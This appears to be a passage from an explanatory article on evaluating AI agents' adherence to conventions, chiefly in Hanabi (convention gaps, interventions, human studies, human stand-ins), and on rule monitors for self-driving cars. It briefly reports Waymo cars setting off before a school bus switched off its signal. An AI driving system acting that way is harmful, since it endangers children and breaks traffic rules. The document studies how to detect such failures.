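- **Expectation.** The partner gives the colour hint counting on the agent to play the card, and is right to.

### The right card for another reason

An agent might play a card only when it is certain that the card fits. If its partner tends to name a card's rank early and its colour once the card is playable, the agent will keep the card after the rank hint and play it after the colour hint, as the convention prescribes. But it plays only because it then knows both the rank and the colour, so it would not play the card after a colour hint alone.

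Fukushima and colleagues simulated games among seven rule-based programs, four of which played only cards that could not fail. The convention gap is how much less often plays fail than would be expected from the literal content of the hints. For these four programs it is exactly zero, whatever their partners' hints convey.

Level-1 off-belief agents score nearly 21 points with almost no conventions, so a high score does not show that an agent relies on them. Better players also do not necessarily rely more on convention. Fukushima and Puphal report that level-5 off-belief agents averaged 24.16 points and the people in their online games averaged 18.52, yet the people had the larger gap.

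### Scores with separately trained partners

Cross-play is the weakest of the usual tests. It detects private codes, but a good result doesn't show which convention the agents share. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents from a self-play method that encourages randomness during training. Agents from separate runs averaged 24.43 points with one another, but only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows the basic conventions of the online Hanabi community.

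A game's score also combines about twenty plays, so it is a poor measure of how an agent handles rare cases. In the 425 online games, people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card only 238 times. An agent could misunderstand every such hint and its average score would drop only slightly.

### Counting responses to each signal

A more informative test is to count what the agent does after each kind of signal, as researchers did for the agents trained with instructRL. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into finer categories, based on the partner's last action, the hints the card had received, the card's position in the hand and the number of tokens left.

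Broad categories can hide prediction errors that cancel out. When Fukushima and colleagues paired a level-1 off-belief agent with a level-5 partner, the level-1 agent's plays failed about as often as predicted from the literal content. But its plays of cards that no hint had pointed to failed 19.5 percentage points more often than predicted, and its plays of cards with one hint failed 2.5 points less often.

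Narrow categories take many games to measure because their situations are rare. Fukushima and Puphal required between 52 and 139 plays in a category, depending on the agent, to estimate a gap to within about 5 points. A situation that arises once in 200 games would therefore take more than 10,000 games to measure.

Even with enough data, counts can be misleading about the cause. The cautious agent would pass, because its partner's habits make colour hints coincide with certainty. Fukushima and colleagues proved that if the deck is fairly shuffled and players use only what they have seen in the game, a gap that persists over many games means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. It doesn't follow that the player understood that information. In one simulation, a program that played whichever card its partner had hinted at reached a gap of 15.5 points,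 because the partner hinted at playable cards.

### Changing only the signal

To find out what caused an agent's action, a tester can stop the game, replace the partner's last hint and see whether the agent acts differently. But a different hint usually has different literal content too, so the tester needs positions in which both hints leave the agent facing the same risk.

In one test position, the red stack has reached 2 and the others are empty. The agent holds a red 3 that no hint has yet touched, and it has no other red cards or 3s. It can see two 3s of other colours, but no red cards except those in the stack.

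| Hint | Unseen cards that fit the hint | Playable ones among them | Chance that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| "3" | 8 | 2 | 25% |

An agent that judges only the immediate risk has no reason to treat the hints "red" and "3" differently. One that follows the convention plays the card after "red" and keeps it after "3". A single position isn't conclusive, because a card known to be red and a card known to be a 3 have different prospects later in the game. A consistent difference over many matched positions would be hard to explain without the convention.

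Researchers can also leave the signal alone and block the response. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing cards in the situation that contributed most to their gap, and the score fell by 0.39 points. But blocking plays at random, equally often, lowered the score by 0.27 points, and the remaining 0.12 was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the random comparison, a drop caused mostly by disruption would have looked like the value of a convention.

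The size of the loss also depends on what is blocked. When the researchers prevented agents from responding immediately to a colour hint, the agents lost 2.03 points and made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When the researchers banned playing cards known only by colour, the agents lost 5.77 points.

These interventions can put the agent in positions it would never reach in normal play, and its behaviour in those positions may be unrepresentative. They also don't test whether a human partner expects the response.

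### Playing with people

Only people can supply evidence about people's expectations. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which people played Hanabi with strangers who were either expert players or one of two AI agents. All players had random usernames, and the agents paused before acting so that their speed would not reveal them. Overall, both agents were better partners than the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. When experts played with other experts, however, they tended to do better than the agents did. The groups were small, but this would be expected if experts share conventions that the agents had not fully learned.

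A team can score well even when people don't understand their machine partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program built from hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot on seven of eight direct comparisons, including trust, reliability and how well they understood it. The exception was mental workload, and comments suggest that some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

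Some people preferred the partner with whom they did much worse. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference:

| Participant | Total over three games, Other-Play | Total over three games, SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do with an unpredictable partner. If so, the experts rated the agent lower because they expected hints to have particular meanings.

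The later study *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 participants and confirmed only part of this. Team score was again a poor guide to how much people liked a partner. It accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in liking (a correlation of 0.35), or 4 per cent (0.20) without an agent that played at random. But people rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent about equally, so the preference for hand-written rules may have been particular to the 2021 participants, most of whom were experienced.

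### Human stand-ins

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues replaces people with programs trained on records of human games. It provides two of these programs for two-player Hanabi and two for the three-player game.

The researchers built them in two stages. First, they trained networks to predict what a person did next, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. These imitations coped badly with situations missing from the records. When they played with their own copies, the two-player imitations scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player ones in 76 and 66 per cent. In the second stage, the networks improved through self-play while training reduced

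(1 − λ) × the self-play loss + λ × a penalty for departing from the imitation

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the stand-in must keep to human play. Afterwards, all four scored zero in fewer than 1 per cent of games. The two-player stand-ins averaged about 22.8 points.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested in three ways whether the stand-ins still played like people. First, they paired the stand-ins with the original imitations. Most games went well, though some failed completely. Second, they compared the stand-ins' choices with human moves kept out of training. The two-player stand-ins' most likely action matched the person's move 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 points below the imitations. Third, they compared two general habits. People gave a hint on 47 per cent of the turns when they had a token, and the two-player stand-ins did so on 45 and 48 per cent. The stand-ins also had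 about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

All three checks mainly reflect common situations, so a stand-in could pass them without having learned a rare convention. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be games between the stand-ins and people, which they leave to future work.

Entrants receive only 3,079 of the human games, because the challenge is meant to encourage methods that need little human data. The stand-ins stay on the organisers' server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games. The level-4 off-belief agent led the first two-player leaderboard with 21.04 points. An agent trained to play well with an imitation of the released games came second with 19.41. An agent that only imitated those games predicted people's moves better than any other entry but came last as a partner, with 2.12, so knowing what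 people usually do is evidently not enough to cooperate with them.

By November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had reached a score of 21.75. They gave language models the rules of Hanabi and up to two hours to write a program that plays it, test the program against itself and revise it. Some models also received a description of the online community's basic conventions. The researchers then trained neural networks by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices, a combination they call a hybrid. The table gives average two-player scores.

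| Agent | With other runs of the same method | With the stand-ins | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The off-belief agent scored 1.34 points less here than on the 2025 leaderboard, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

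The stand-ins and the Will-Hanabi bot are both meant to play like members of the same community, but their results conflict. Describing the conventions to Claude Fable 5.1 raised its program's score with the bot by more than 5 points and lowered it with the stand-ins by about 1. This may be because the bot follows the basic conventions strictly, while the stand-ins learned from players who mix basic and advanced ones. The hybrid did best with both, which is stronger evidence that it follows the community's conventions than a high score with only one would be. Chirra and colleagues did not test the hybrid with people.

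### Optimising for the stand-in

If a model standing in for human players lacks one of their conventions, an agent paired with it can score higher by abandoning that convention. Fukushima and Puphal looked for such gaps by training an imitation on 1,700 of the released games and pairing it with a level-5 off-belief agent. The imitation matched the off-belief agents on the most common convention, playing the newest card straight after a colour hint about it. It failed on hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, as in the finesse. After a colour hint about another card, people's plays failed 61.3 percentage points less often than expected from the hint's literal content, while the imitation's failed 5.7 points more often. When the imitation played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time.

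The amount of data does not fully explain these failures, since an imitation of level-5 off-belief play, trained on the same number of games, kept most of that agent's conventions. The conventions missing from the imitation of human play were the rare ones. An agent practising with the human imitation would lose lives when it tried a finesse and would learn not to try it, though experienced people would have understood the move.

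The official stand-ins, which Fukushima and Puphal did not measure, may not share this fault. They learned from more than 50 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play. Keeping the stand-ins hidden makes it hard to tune an agent to them deliberately, but researchers who read the leaderboard are still likely to favour methods that suit these partners.

One safeguard is to test the same agents with people and with stand-ins for them, and check that the agents rank in the same order in both tests. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with both kinds of partner, including 40 people.

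### Checking traffic rules while driving

On the road, software can check every moment of a journey against a written rule, so rare cases need not escape notice. Suppose the rule is that a car that has stopped for a school bus must stay still until the bus switches off its signal. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, expresses this as

always (stopped for a bus with its signal on → stationary until the signal is off)

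A program can turn the formula into a monitor with three states: driving, waiting and violation. When the car stops for the bus, the monitor moves from driving to waiting. It then receives updates several times a second on whether the signal is on and whether the car is moving. If the signal turns off before the car moves, the monitor returns to driving. If the car moves first, the monitor records a violation. This monitor would have caught the Waymos that set off before a school bus had switched off its lights, provided their cameras recognised the lights.

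*No driver, No Regulation* (2022) describes earlier research that monitored vehicles in this way and used driving data to correct the monitor's errors. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so it can express a rule such as "signal for at least three seconds before changing lanes". Other logics handle exceptions and conflicts between rules, such as when a delivery truck blocks a car's lane beside a double yellow line. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites formal versions of the rules for interstates and intersections.

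*No driver, No Regulation* points out that even written traffic laws are hard to reduce to fixed formulas, because people interpret their wording differently. A formula for keeping a "safe distance", for example, needs a number of metres or seconds that the law may not give.

Unwritten conventions are even harder to test, because there is no official text to translate and the important facts are not all visible. A monitor can record that a car stood beside a family for 11 seconds and then moved. Whether the car broke a convention depends on whether the family took the pause as an offer to let them cross, and on whether people there normally would. An engineer could write a substitute rule, such as "after waiting three seconds for someone at the kerb, do not start until they have crossed or turned away". But the engineer would have to observe local people to set the three seconds, and the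 rule would go out of date if their habits changed.

A monitor also checks only what the car does. A car that stays still because its software has crashed satisfies the school-bus formula perfectly.

### Testing what people expect

Researchers often use questionnaires to study the human side. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduces scales for rating how cooperative a partner seems, based partly on data from 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned one. But people can find a partner cooperative even when they misjudge what it will do.

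A more direct method is to stop a recording just before the machine acts and ask people what it will do next and how sure they are. If they are 95 per cent sure on average that a car will wait, but it waits in only 80 per cent of the recordings, they are overconfident. The tester can also switch off the car's external display. If people's predictions stay the same, they are not relying on the display. In a 2025 study, Siu and colleagues let people press a button during play when an agent's move seemed questionable, which shows when their expectations failed.

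Records of play can reveal mistaken expectations too. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,035 games between people and three AI agents. Two agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt particular actions. The third, Outer, chose hints only to inform. When people played a card as their next action after a hint, the card failed 7.6 per cent of the time with Full, 8.3 per cent with Intentional and 30.8 per cent with Outer. People seem to have treated Outer's hints as instructions when they were not. Differences between players cannot explain this, because all 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger convention gap with Full.

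People also made mistakes when they played cards that no hint had touched. With AI partners, these cards failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 72 per cent predicted from the literal content. In the online games between people, they failed 22 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 69 per cent. The online players were probably more experienced, so the difference may not be due entirely to the partner.

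A company can make a correct expectation false by updating the machine. Suppose it replaces the colour-instructed Hanabi agent with the rank-instructed one. The average score with copies of itself barely changes, so the update looks harmless. But the hints for "play" and "keep" have swapped, and a person who learned the old meanings will misread the new agent. Waymo's change of driving style likewise affected people who had learned to expect its cars to drive politely.

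Developers could look for such changes before releasing an update. They could run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and list every case where the two act differently. They could then ask people who know the old version well to predict what the new one will do in those cases, since newcomers have no expectations for the update to break. Developers could also pair the new version with the old one, as a stand-in for a partner who has learned the old behaviour.
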